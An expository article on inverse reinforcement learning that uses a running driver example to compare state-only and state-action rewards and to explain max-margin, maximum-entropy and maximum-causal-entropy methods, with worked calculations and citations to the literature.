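# When inverse reinforcement learning fails: demonstrators whose behaviour no state-dependent reward explains

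## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which attaches a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL starts with the actions of a demonstrator, who may be a person, an animal or another program, and looks for a reward function that would account for them. Most papers call the demonstrator "the expert", though many demonstrators are not very good at the task.

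Ng and Russell (2000) formally stated the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They intended the methods for passing skills on to machines and for finding out what reward a natural system optimises. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) name Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

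Inverse reinforcement learning requires an assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour. The classic methods usually assume that the demonstrator plans, perfectly or with some noise, for a reward that depends only on the state of the world. People who act from habit, misjudge the traffic or dislike a certain kind of turn may not fit that description, and the inferred reward can then be wrong in ways that more data won't fix.

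### A driver on the way home

IRL papers nearly always describe the demonstrator's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made in sequence. An MDP has states, actions and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

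For example, a driver at a junction might choose between a bridge and a ring road. The bridge leads home in one step with probability 3/4 and into a traffic jam with probability 1/4, and getting home from the jam takes one more step. The ring road always takes two steps, and both of its exits lead home. Arriving home is worth 10 and ends the trip, sitting in the jam is worth −4, and the junction and the ring road are worth 0.

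A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if one action always has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. A policy's value function V(s) is the total discounted reward to expect from state s onwards. Its Q-function Q(s,a) is the same total for a driver who takes action a first and follows the policy after that. For the best possible policy, which a star marks, the Bellman equations tie the two together:

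Q⋆(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′)

V⋆(s) = maxₐ Q⋆(s,a)

With γ = 0.9, the jam has value −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 and the ring road has value 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the junction, the bridge has a Q-value of 0.9 × (¾ × 10 + ¼ × 5) = 7.875 and the ring road has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the driver should take the ring road. A less patient driver with γ = 0.5 and the same rewards gets 3.875 for the bridge and 2.5 for the ring road, and should take the bridge.

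### What the reward may depend on

This example uses a state-only reward, R(s). At any given junction, R(s) is the same whichever way the driver turns, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. Oh shows this algebraically in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An action therefore affects reward only through the states it leads to.

A state-only reward cannot always penalise one action without penalising another. Suppose a driver can leave the ring road for home by a left turn across oncoming traffic or by an easy right turn. The left turn takes effort wherever it leads. A state-action reward, R(s,a), can record this directly as R(ring road, left exit) = −3. A state-only reward cannot, because lowering the reward for home also penalises the right turn, and lowering the reward for the ring road penalises both exits equally. A modeller could split "home" into "home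 after a left turn" and "home after a right turn", but that changes the states and not just the reward.

Some authors also let the reward depend on the landing state, as R(s,a,s′). An example is a penalty of 4 that applies only when a trip over the bridge ends in the jam. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging over the possible landing states turns any such reward into an R(s,a) that gives every policy the same value as the original does. If the chance of a jam is one in four, the average is a flat penalty of 1 for choosing the bridge. This average holds only for the transition probabilities used to compute it. If roadworks double the chance of a jam, the flat penalty must double too.

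### Running the problem backwards

In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the policy, the transition probabilities and usually the discount factor, and has to find the reward. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume that the analyst knows the entire policy. Since real recordings are finite, the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories.

The policy and the transitions are still not enough to determine the reward. A driver who keeps ending up in the jam may like sitting in traffic, or may hate it and plan badly, and the record of trips can't show which. The analyst therefore has to assume a behavioural model, a rule that turns a reward into a policy, and invert it to infer the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), like earlier work, treats a correct model of the human as instrumental to finding the right reward. A complete model is out of reach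 because, as Skalse and Abate remark, building one would amount to solving many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most algorithms instead use one of three simple rules.

An **optimal** demonstrator only takes actions that maximise Q⋆(s,a). Unless actions tie, each state has one such action, so an optimal policy is generically deterministic. Rawat and Rust note that this is awkward because most policies that researchers estimate from real behaviour are stochastic.

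**Boltzmann-rational.** The demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp(Q⋆(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q⋆(s,b)/α)

This formula is the softmax of the optimal Q-function, where b runs over the available actions and α is the temperature. Behaviour is almost optimal when α is near zero, and almost uniformly random when α is very large. (Many papers, including Skalse and Abate's, write β for 1/α and call β the temperature, which causes some confusion.) The driver takes the ring road 56% of the time at temperature 1 and about 90% of the time at temperature 0.1.

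**Maximum causal entropy (MCE).** The demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus α times the entropy of the policy in each state, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The resulting policy is again a softmax at temperature α, but of a different function:

Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s,b)/α)

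The two noisy models are easy to confuse, but they value later choices differently. If we ignore the effort of the left turn, the ring road has two equally good exits to the same place. A Boltzmann-rational driver makes noisy choices but values each road as if every later choice will be perfect, so the second exit adds nothing. In the MCE model, the freedom to randomise has value in itself, so having two exits raises the ring road's value by α log 2, or about 0.69 at temperature 1, and the probability of taking it rises from 56% to 70%.

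Skalse and Abate offer one defence of modelling a person this way. Someone with limited planning ability may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections they could miss, and the entropy term roughly captures this preference for plans that still work after a mistake. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress the practical advantage that the model can treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so it gives any sampled set of demonstrations a probability above zero.

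### Too many rewards, or none

Once the analyst has picked a behavioural model, the search for a reward can fail in two quite different ways.

One is ambiguity, meaning that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, because no action gains or loses anything. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and they too have to deal with a constant reward that fits the data but doesn't separate good behaviour from bad. Less trivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour. The driver who takes the ring road may hate jams, as above, but the same choice is optimal for a driver who doesn't mind jams and gets 2 points of pleasure from the ring road's scenery. For that driver, the ring road scores 9.9 and the bridge 8.775.

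Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all their algorithms. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) emphasise that it remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They also show that, under an entropy-regularised model, demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can narrow down the candidate rewards.

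The other failure is that no allowed reward fits. In the earlier example of the ring road's two exits, suppose the driver takes the easy right turn 95 times in 100. Both exits lead home, so every state-only reward gives them equal Q-values, and the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models both predict an even split. Changing R(s) or the temperature does not alter that prediction, and recording a thousand more trips would only make the mismatch clearer. A state-action reward can reproduce the 95% exactly, with a penalty of log 19 (about 2.9) on the left turn at temperature 1.

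A policy is explainable if the assumed behavioural model would produce it for at least one reward in the allowed class. This driver's policy is explainable with R(s,a) but not with R(s). Gleave and Toyer's point about probabilities above zero means that the state-only model gives any finite run of right turns some chance of happening, but the model still can't produce a driver who prefers right turns.

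Skalse and Abate build the same distinction into their definition of robustness. They treat the assumed model and the true source of the behaviour as two functions from rewards to policies, and they require that the assumed model can produce every policy the true source can produce. In their example, a model that yields only deterministic policies violates this requirement when it is applied to data from a stochastic policy. They call the algorithm's behaviour in that case "undefined" until someone specifies the algorithm further.

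Under the optimal model, the all-zero reward can make one failure look like the other, because every policy is optimal under that reward. Showing that the observed behaviour is optimal under a reward is informative only if the reward favours that behaviour over some alternative. Without that requirement, an algorithm can return a formally correct answer for behaviour that no meaningful reward in its class would produce.

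### Copying the driver, or learning what the driver wants

How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. In imitation, the aim is a machine that behaves like the demonstrator, and the simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to map states to actions and infers no reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* why inferring a reward can still be useful. A robot that has cloned a driver's turns across a city can fail at an intersection the driver never visited, while one that has learned the driver's preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can choose a sensible road there.

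For this purpose, the inferred reward need not be the true one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the demonstrator as maximising a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or time in traffic. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of those features. If the learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's, and the true weight vector has length at most 1, the two policies differ in value by at most ε under the true reward. Gammelli and colleagues derive this in three lines, without using the reward that the algorithm recovered.

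But the guarantee depends on the feature list. If every feature describes a state, a learner can match all the totals exactly and still make the awkward left turn half the time, incurring a penalty that no feature on the list captures.

Learning what the demonstrator wants is a more demanding use, because the reward itself is now the output. Suppose the city rebuilds the bridge so that it never jams. The driver who hates jams should switch to it (9 against 8.1), while the driver who likes the scenery should stay on the ring road (9.9 against 9). Before the change, a copy of their old behaviour would have served either driver equally well. Skalse and Abate prove this more generally. Under the three standard models, ambiguity does no harm as long as the reward is used in the environment where the algorithm learned it, but the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new environment.

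Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied too little for researchers to predict the effect of a cut from past behaviour alone. The researchers estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would respond to other tax rates. They concluded that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. This conclusion depends on the estimated preferences being accurate.

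This second use matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that it is extremely difficult to write a reward function by hand that no system can maximise in some unintended way. IRL in its most general form could instead learn human preferences from raw observations of human behaviour. But a system will then act on the inferred reward, including its errors, in situations where nobody has demonstrated anything. A car that had learned a state-only reward from the driver above would value the two exits equally, and would keep turning left across oncoming traffic however many of the driver's trips it had on record.

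## How max-margin methods assume an optimal demonstrator

The oldest IRL algorithms search for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, which is why they are called max-margin methods. Between 2000 and 2006, three papers relaxed the requirement that the demonstrator be optimal, from a strict condition to a preference with a penalty for violations. The state-only reward was a modelling choice that none of the three methods requires, and the last method defines features on state-action pairs.

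### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell begin with the case where the analyst knows the demonstrator's entire policy, which assigns one action to each state. P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, and Pₐ is the matrix under a policy that takes action a everywhere. The value function satisfies V = R + γP_πV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The value of every state is therefore a linear function of the unknown rewards.

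A policy is optimal if no change of action in any single state would improve on it. Since a state-only reward drops out of that comparison, the condition involves only the values of the next states:

(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, explains that a policy is optimal if and only if the reward satisfies a set of inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action.

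Take the driver who always chooses the ring road, and write h, j and g for the unknown rewards of home, the jam and the ring road. With γ = 0.9, the ring road is worth g + 0.9h. The bridge leads to home (worth h) three times in four and to the jam (worth j + 0.9h) otherwise. The inequality at the junction simplifies to

g ≥ 0.075h + 0.25j

The driver's real reward (h = 10, j = −4, g = 0) satisfies the inequality, since 0 is more than −0.25. The scenery lover's reward (10, 0, 2) and the all-zero reward also satisfy it. At the ring road's two exits, the inequality is 0 ≥ 0, so every state-only reward satisfies it, whichever way the driver turns.

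Choosing one of these rewards requires a further criterion. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) explains Ng and Russell's criterion step by step. The objective adds up, over all states, the margin by which the demonstrated action's value exceeds that of the alternatives. Doubling a reward doubles every margin, so the program also needs a cap on the size of the reward. An optional penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, favours rewards that are zero in most states. The objective and constraints are linear or easy to make linear, so standard software can solve the problem quickly.

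For the driver, the ring road's Q-value exceeds the bridge's by 0.9g − 0.0675h − 0.225j, where g, h and j are the rewards for the ring road, home and the jam. If rewards must lie between −10 and 10 and there is no penalty on their size, this gap is widest at g = 10, h = −10 and j = −10. The driver wants to get home, but this reward penalises arriving there. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the program sets the rewards for home and the jam to zero and keeps only the 10 points for the ring road. With λ above 0.9, it sets all three to zero. The driver is optimal for a state-only reward, so both of the method's assumptions hold, but the method still returns a different reward because it selects for wide gaps and simple rewards.

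The method's inequalities assume an optimal demonstrator and make no allowance for mistakes. The program also requires one action per state, so an analyst would have to record a driver who turns right 95 times in 100 as always turning right. The method relies on a state-only reward when it cancels R(s) from each inequality. Ng and Russell's mathematics would also work with a state-action reward, since each inequality would gain the term R(s,π(s)) − R(s,a) and stay linear. But a reward of 1 for every action the demonstrator took and 0 for every other action would then satisfy every inequality, for any deterministic policy.

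Ng and Russell relaxed the optimality condition for very large state spaces. In this setting, they write the reward as a weighted sum of features and check only a sample of states. Parr notes that a soft penalty replaces the strict inequalities in case no weighting of the features makes the policy optimal.

Their third algorithm uses recorded trajectories instead of the list of inequalities. According to The Gradient, it estimates the demonstrator's total reward, finds weights that make this total higher than those of some generated policies, computes a new policy that does well under those weights, and repeats.

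### Abbeel and Ng's loop

Abbeel and Ng turned this last idea into a method with a guarantee. Their motivating example was highway driving. They could drive competently but did not believe they could specify how to weigh a safe following distance against, say, a slight preference for the middle lane. They reported that, in practice, engineers kept adjusting reward functions by hand until the machine behaved as they wanted.

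In symbols, their weighted sum of features is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists k features, each between 0 and 1, and w lists their unknown weights. A policy with feature expectations μ then has value w·μ. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, that give the demonstrator the largest lead over the best of the policies found so far.
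3. If that lead is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine performs to separate two groups of points, here the demonstrator's feature expectations and those of the earlier policies. The limit on the length of w makes this a quadratic program instead of a linear one. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that needs only projections onto lines, and it converged slightly faster in their tests.

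In the ring road example, three features mark whether the driver is at home, in the jam or on the ring road. The driver's feature expectations are (0.81, 0, 0.9). If the loop starts from a policy that takes the bridge, with feature expectations (0.8775, 0.225, 0), step 2 gives weights of about −0.07 for home, −0.24 for the jam and 0.97 for the ring road. The best policy for those weights takes the ring road and has the same feature expectations as the driver, so the loop stops after one round with a perfect copy.

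Suppose a less consistent driver takes the ring road 56% of the time, like the Boltzmann-rational driver at temperature 1. The loop finds the bridge policy and the ring-road policy, then stops because no reward weights score the driver higher than both. Neither policy alone matches the driver's totals, so Abbeel and Ng mix them. Before each trip, the learner picks the ring road with probability 0.56 and the bridge otherwise, and keeps that choice for the whole trip.

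Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after a number of rounds that grows roughly as k log k in the number of features and 1/ε² in the accuracy. They also bound the data it needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result holds if the number of recorded trajectories is at least

m = 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

### What the guarantee covers

A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations performs exactly as well as the demonstrator under every reward that is linear in the features, so the learner doesn't have to identify the true one. This holds whether or not the demonstrator is optimal. Abbeel and Ng suggest thinking of the demonstrator as optimal but say they do not require it, and describe the demonstrator as trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding".

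The learner then repeats the demonstrator's mistakes. Under the real reward, the driver who takes the ring road 56% of the time collects about 8.0, as does the mixed policy, while the best policy collects 8.1. For imitation, then, the method doesn't need to assume an optimal demonstrator, but it does need a linear reward, because the proof depends on writing value as w·μ.

The guarantee does not cover the weights. In the example, the copy was perfect even though the weight for home had the wrong sign. On the rebuilt road network, where the bridge never jams, a car that plans with the learned weights would stay on the ring road when the real driver would not. Optimality matters again if the weights are read as preferences, because step 2 assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour should score highest.

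Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. They tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each on a highway where the car always moved faster than the traffic. The algorithm used 15 features, which described the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, a person picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. In every style, the learned driving looked like the demonstration. When the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible, collisions took up 11.7% of the demonstration and 13.3% of the learned driving.

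Most of the weights made sense too. Collisions got a negative weight in the "nice" style and a positive one in the "nasty" style. But the nice style was supposed to rank the middle lane above the left lane, and their weights were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. In another style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, yet collisions got a small positive weight. Nobody had written down a true reward for these drives, so the weights couldn't be checked against one. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the copies either, because each style had only one demonstrated trajectory. With 15 features and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 190, even if the permitted error is half the possible range of values.

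The guarantee also weakens when the features cannot fully express the true reward. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by some error at each state, Abbeel and Ng show that the learner's loss from this mismatch is at most proportional to the largest such error. The constant of proportionality can be large. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 10. The errors can have opposite signs along the demonstrator's and the learner's paths, so the total loss can reach 20.

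A penalty on an action can be missing from the feature list in the same way. If a left turn off the ring road carries a penalty of 3, a learner that matches the three state features but turns left half the time has an expected value of 8.1 − 1.35 = 6.75, less than the 7.875 it would have got from the bridge.

Adding one state-action feature for the left turn would solve the problem within the same method. Abbeel and Ng note in a footnote that state-action rewards pose no additional difficulty, because the same algorithms work with features of the form φ(s,a). They add that a separate feature for each state-action pair would allow any reward. With those features, however, matching the demonstrator means matching how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, which amounts to copying the policy.

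### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted to teach mobile robots to plan routes across open country. Such robots already have software that describes the terrain and software that finds the lowest-cost path over a map of costs. Engineers usually wrote the conversion from terrain to costs by hand. Ratliff and colleagues learn it from example paths, often over several maps with different starts and goals, hoping that it will also give suitable costs on new maps.

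Each training example i consists of a map, a demonstrated path yᵢ and a loss Lᵢ(y), which measures how far any other path y departs from the demonstration. A simple loss counts the places that y visits and the demonstrator did not. Write fᵢ(y) for the total features along a path. The method then chooses weights w and slack variables ζᵢ to

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ βᵢζᵢ

subject to w·fᵢ(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y) for every path y

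Here n is the number of examples, βᵢ corrects for their different lengths and C sets how heavily slack is penalised. Without the slack, the constraint would require the demonstrated path to outscore every other path by at least that path's loss. The required margin is small for a near-copy of the demonstration and large for a path through the middle of a building. The margin also penalises the all-zero reward, because with w = 0 every path scores the same and the slack must be at least the largest loss of any path.

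The slack variable ζᵢ relaxes the requirement that the demonstrator be strictly optimal. If no weights can rank the demonstrator's path first, ζᵢ makes up the shortfall and adds a penalty to the objective. Ratliff and colleagues therefore call their approach "agnostic" about whether a real reward lies behind the behaviour. They contrast it with matching feature expectations, which they consider suited to cases where the demonstrator acts near-optimally and a learner can come close to matching the features.

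The method still relies partly on optimality. Its constraint compares the demonstration with the best available plan, and the robot always acts on an optimal plan for the learned weights. One of the paper's theorems shows that, for a learner that meets maps one at a time, total loss grows more slowly than the number of maps. The theorem assumes that a single set of weights could, with hindsight, satisfy every constraint without slack. Where no such weights exist, the paper claims only a weaker guarantee.

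Ratliff and colleagues' method uses features of state-action pairs, so the reward can depend on the action without any change to the algorithm. In the driver example, suppose the loss is 1 for a left turn that the driver did not take, and ignore discounting. If all the features describe states, the two exits score the same under any weights, so the slack must be at least 1 however long training continues. With a feature for left turns, a weight of −1 satisfies that constraint with no slack. Ratliff and colleagues also note that kernels, which let linear methods fit curved functions, extend the approach to nonlinear rewards.

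To find the weights, the algorithm adds the loss to the current reward on each map, which raises the reward of bad places, and runs an ordinary planner. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planner's path. If the demonstrated path still scores highest with the loss added, its original reward exceeds that of the other paths by a margin.

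In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained on a single path over a satellite image. A path that kept to the road produced road-following on a different part of the map, and one that kept to the trees produced hiding. In another experiment, they used laser scans from a helicopter and compared the method with behavioural cloning, using a classifier that predicted the next step directly. The classifier typically got 70 to 85% of steps right, but its paths were poor. If errors are independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy gets 20 steps in a row right only about 4% of the time. Costs that a trainer had labelled by hand gave better paths than the classifier, but clearly worse ones than the learned costs. These results support planning with a learned reward as a way to imitate, but they don't test whether the reward was the demonstrator's own, and Ratliff and colleagues don't claim that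 it was.

### Why researchers preferred simple rewards

If state-action rewards were available all along, the preference for R(s) needs explaining. The best-known argument is that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which The Gradient quotes from Ng and Russell. Abbeel and Ng use almost the same words, but they present the claim as a presupposition on which reinforcement learning rests, not as a finding.

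The claim about brevity has some support. Abbeel and Ng cite studies of movement in which a simple reward accounts for complicated behaviour. For example, much of how primates move their limbs follows from keeping the motion as smooth as possible. They also tested the practical benefit on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. Their algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions, because it had only 64 weights to learn. However, the test conditions were favourable, since the demonstrator was optimal and the reward was a weighted sum of the features supplied.

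*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that another agent can use a learned reward unchanged if it shares the environment and goals, or as a useful starting point if its problem differs slightly, for instance by having some extra states. The evidence on whether learned rewards do transfer comes later.

All of this favours learning a reward over copying a policy, but it does much less to favour R(s) over R(s,a), since a penalty on left turns is as brief as a penalty on jams and carries over to a new city as well. The case for leaving actions out is mainly that there are fewer rewards to learn. A table of state-only rewards for the grid has 16,384 entries, while a state-action table with four actions has 65,536. Recordings often contain little information about what each action is worth in itself, so the extra entries are easy to overfit. The extreme case is a reward that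 gives 1 for each recorded action. A few well-chosen action features avoid most of this problem, but the modeller has to know beforehand which actions the demonstrator might care about.

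## How maximum-entropy methods assume a noisy planner

Real drivers are inconsistent, and max-margin methods handle this poorly. For example, many mixtures of Abbeel and Ng's deterministic policies can match the same feature totals, and their method gives no reason to prefer one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a rule that selects a single stochastic policy.

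### The least committed distribution

The maximum-entropy method assigns a probability P(ζ) to every path ζ. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path, and f̃ their average over the recordings. The expected feature totals under P must equal f̃. Many distributions satisfy this constraint, and the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some paths without any basis in the feature totals.

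Suppose for now that every action has one certain outcome. The problem is then to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

Attach a vector of multipliers w to the feature constraint and a multiplier λ to the other, and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + λ = 0

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If w·f(ζ) is the total reward of a path, paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by e (about 2.7). But the derivation used only feature totals and entropy, so calling w·f(ζ) a reward is an interpretation added afterwards.

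Suppose the bridge never jams, and ignore discounting. The driver then has three paths home: the bridge, the ring road with its left exit, and the ring road with its right exit. If all three have the same reward, the MCE model gives each a probability of 1/3, so the ring road gets 2/3. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the bridge 1/2 and each ring-road path 1/4. Ziebart and colleagues use a very similar example to criticise the Boltzmann-rational model, because equally good plans can have different probabilities in it and the best plan may not be the most probable. In their own model, as in the MCE model, adding a third exit to the same place would raise the ring road's probability to 3/4.

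### Fitting the weights

Finding this distribution amounts to choosing the w that makes the recorded paths most likely under the formula. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ|w) f(ζ)

which is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. With certain outcomes, the likelihood has no misleading local peaks, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

Suppose a driver splits trips evenly between the two roads, and a single feature marks the ring road. At w = 0 the model predicts the ring road 2/3 of the time, so the gradient is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6 and the weight falls. It settles at −log 2, or about −0.69, where the model also predicts an even split.

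A real city has far too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the expected counts by dynamic programming:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Work backwards from the destination. For each state and action, add up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that continue from there. An action's share of its state's total is the probability of taking it.
3. Work forwards from the start with those probabilities to find how often the model visits each state.
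4. Multiply the visits by the features, and move the weights in the direction of observed minus expected counts.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the counts match.

The sums in step 2 can grow without limit if drivers can go round in circles. Suppose a driver can choose between two loops at a roundabout, each with a penalty of 0.5. Every extra lap doubles the number of paths but multiplies each path's weight by 0.61, so Z is infinite even though every lap is penalised. Ziebart and colleagues show that the reward weights that maximise entropy keep Z finite when the recorded trips all end in finite time.

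### When outcomes are random

For random transitions, the 2008 paper multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its outcomes:

P(ζ) ≈ exp(w·f(ζ)) × Π P(s′|s,a) / Z(w)

Ziebart and colleagues reached this formula by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same whatever outcomes chance produces. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) later derived it without those assumptions. The formula gives the distribution that, of all path distributions matching the feature counts, is closest to the one the transition probabilities alone would produce, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

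The match is still not exact, because the formula changes the odds of a traffic jam to favour higher rewards, which a driver can't do. The original bridge jams one time in four, with γ = 0.9. If one of the ring road's exits is closed, only one path uses the ring road. A clear run over the bridge has a discounted reward of 9, a run through the jam has 4.5 and the ring road has 8.1. The bridge's paths have a combined weight of ¾e⁹ + ¼e⁴·⁵, or about 6,100, against 3,294 for the ring road, so the formula predicts the ring road on 35% of trips. Both noisy planners from the introduction would take it on 56%. The formula also gives a 0.4% chance of a jam on the bridge, when the true chance is 25%.

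Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to how the formula values an action. Without discounting, the rule is

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp V(s′)

The exponential lets the best possible outcome dominate, which Levine calls optimistic and risk-seeking. In the example, the logarithm of the bridge's combined weight is 8.72, while the bridge's expected value is 7.875. If sitting in the jam had a reward of −1,000, the bridge's expected value would fall to −216, but the formula would still give it 8.71. Gleave and Toyer describe the error as letting the agent obtain a good outcome for a "log cost". For a clear run over the bridge, which has probability ¾, that cost is −log ¾, or only 0.29 points.

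Snoswell and colleagues found a separate flaw in the published algorithm. When transitions are random, it computes only an approximate gradient, as Ziebart confirmed to them. Their exact version learned rewards more accurately, but it fits the same formula and so has the same optimistic bias.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the method by changing the entropy that it maximises. A driver picks a road before finding out whether the bridge is jammed. Causal entropy therefore adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the driver knows at that moment:

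H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The transition probabilities are now fixed, and only the policy can vary. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of the whole path into two terms and show that it also includes the randomness of the outcomes. Using it would give the bridge a bonus of about half a point for unpredictability alone, more than twice the ring road's real lead of 0.225.

The analyst maximises H(π) subject to matching the observed feature expectations. With a multiplier for each feature, the inner problem is to find the policy with the highest discounted total of w·φ(s,a) plus entropy, where φ(s,a) lists the features of a state and action. This can be solved backwards from the last decision. There, the policy maximises

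Σₐ π(a) [q(a) − log π(a)]

where q(a) = w·φ(s,a). Setting the derivative to zero makes π(a) proportional to exp q(a), and the maximum itself is log Σₐ exp q(a). That number becomes the value of the state for the decision before it, and repeating the step gives the soft Bellman equations:

Q_soft(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ_b exp Q_soft(s,b)

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))

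This is the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model from the introduction, at temperature 1. It differs from an ordinary optimal planner only in replacing the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. It still takes an ordinary average over outcomes, so a terrible jam is weighted by its true probability. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) derives the same kind of planner by starting with the path formula and forcing its transition probabilities to equal the true ones.

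The learning loop barely changes. The algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forward to get its expected feature counts, subtracts these from the observed counts, and adds a fraction of the difference to the weights.

### Does the path formula assume a short-sighted driver?

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) argue that the path-based versions implicitly take π(a|s) to be proportional to exp R(s,a), because each step contributes a factor of exp R(s,a) to the path formula and a factor of π(a|s) to the path distribution of a real policy. This would mean that the demonstrator cares only about the immediate reward. They write that many IRL methods make "the tacit assumption that the demonstrator agent is myopic".

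The claim is wrong when transitions are deterministic, meaning each action has only one possible outcome. Z normalises over whole paths, so the probability of a first action depends on everything that can follow it. Gleave and Toyer prove that with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, the MCE planner, which looks all the way ahead, produces exactly the path formula. Suppose two roads are alike except that one always passes through a jam with a reward of −4. A short-sighted driver with a state-only reward would be equally likely to take either road, because R(junction) is the same for both. The path formula sends only 2% of trips through the jam. Cao and colleagues themselves say in an appendix that the path formula agrees with an entropy-regularised planner, their name for the MCE model, when transitions are deterministic.

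With random outcomes, the formula still accounts for later rewards, though too optimistically, but fitting it to data introduces a kind of short-sightedness. The formula multiplies the true chance of landing in a state by the total weight of the paths that continue from there. In a large set of recordings, outcomes occur at their true rates, so the formula can match them exactly only if the paths continuing from each possible outcome have the same total weight. On the bridge, a trip through the jam must therefore score the same as a clear run. Suppose the analyst fixes the reward for home at its true value of 10 and fits the formula to a driver who takes the ring road 56% of the time. The formula fits perfectly with a reward of 1 for the jam and 1.25 for the ring road, although the driver's real rewards are −4 and 0.

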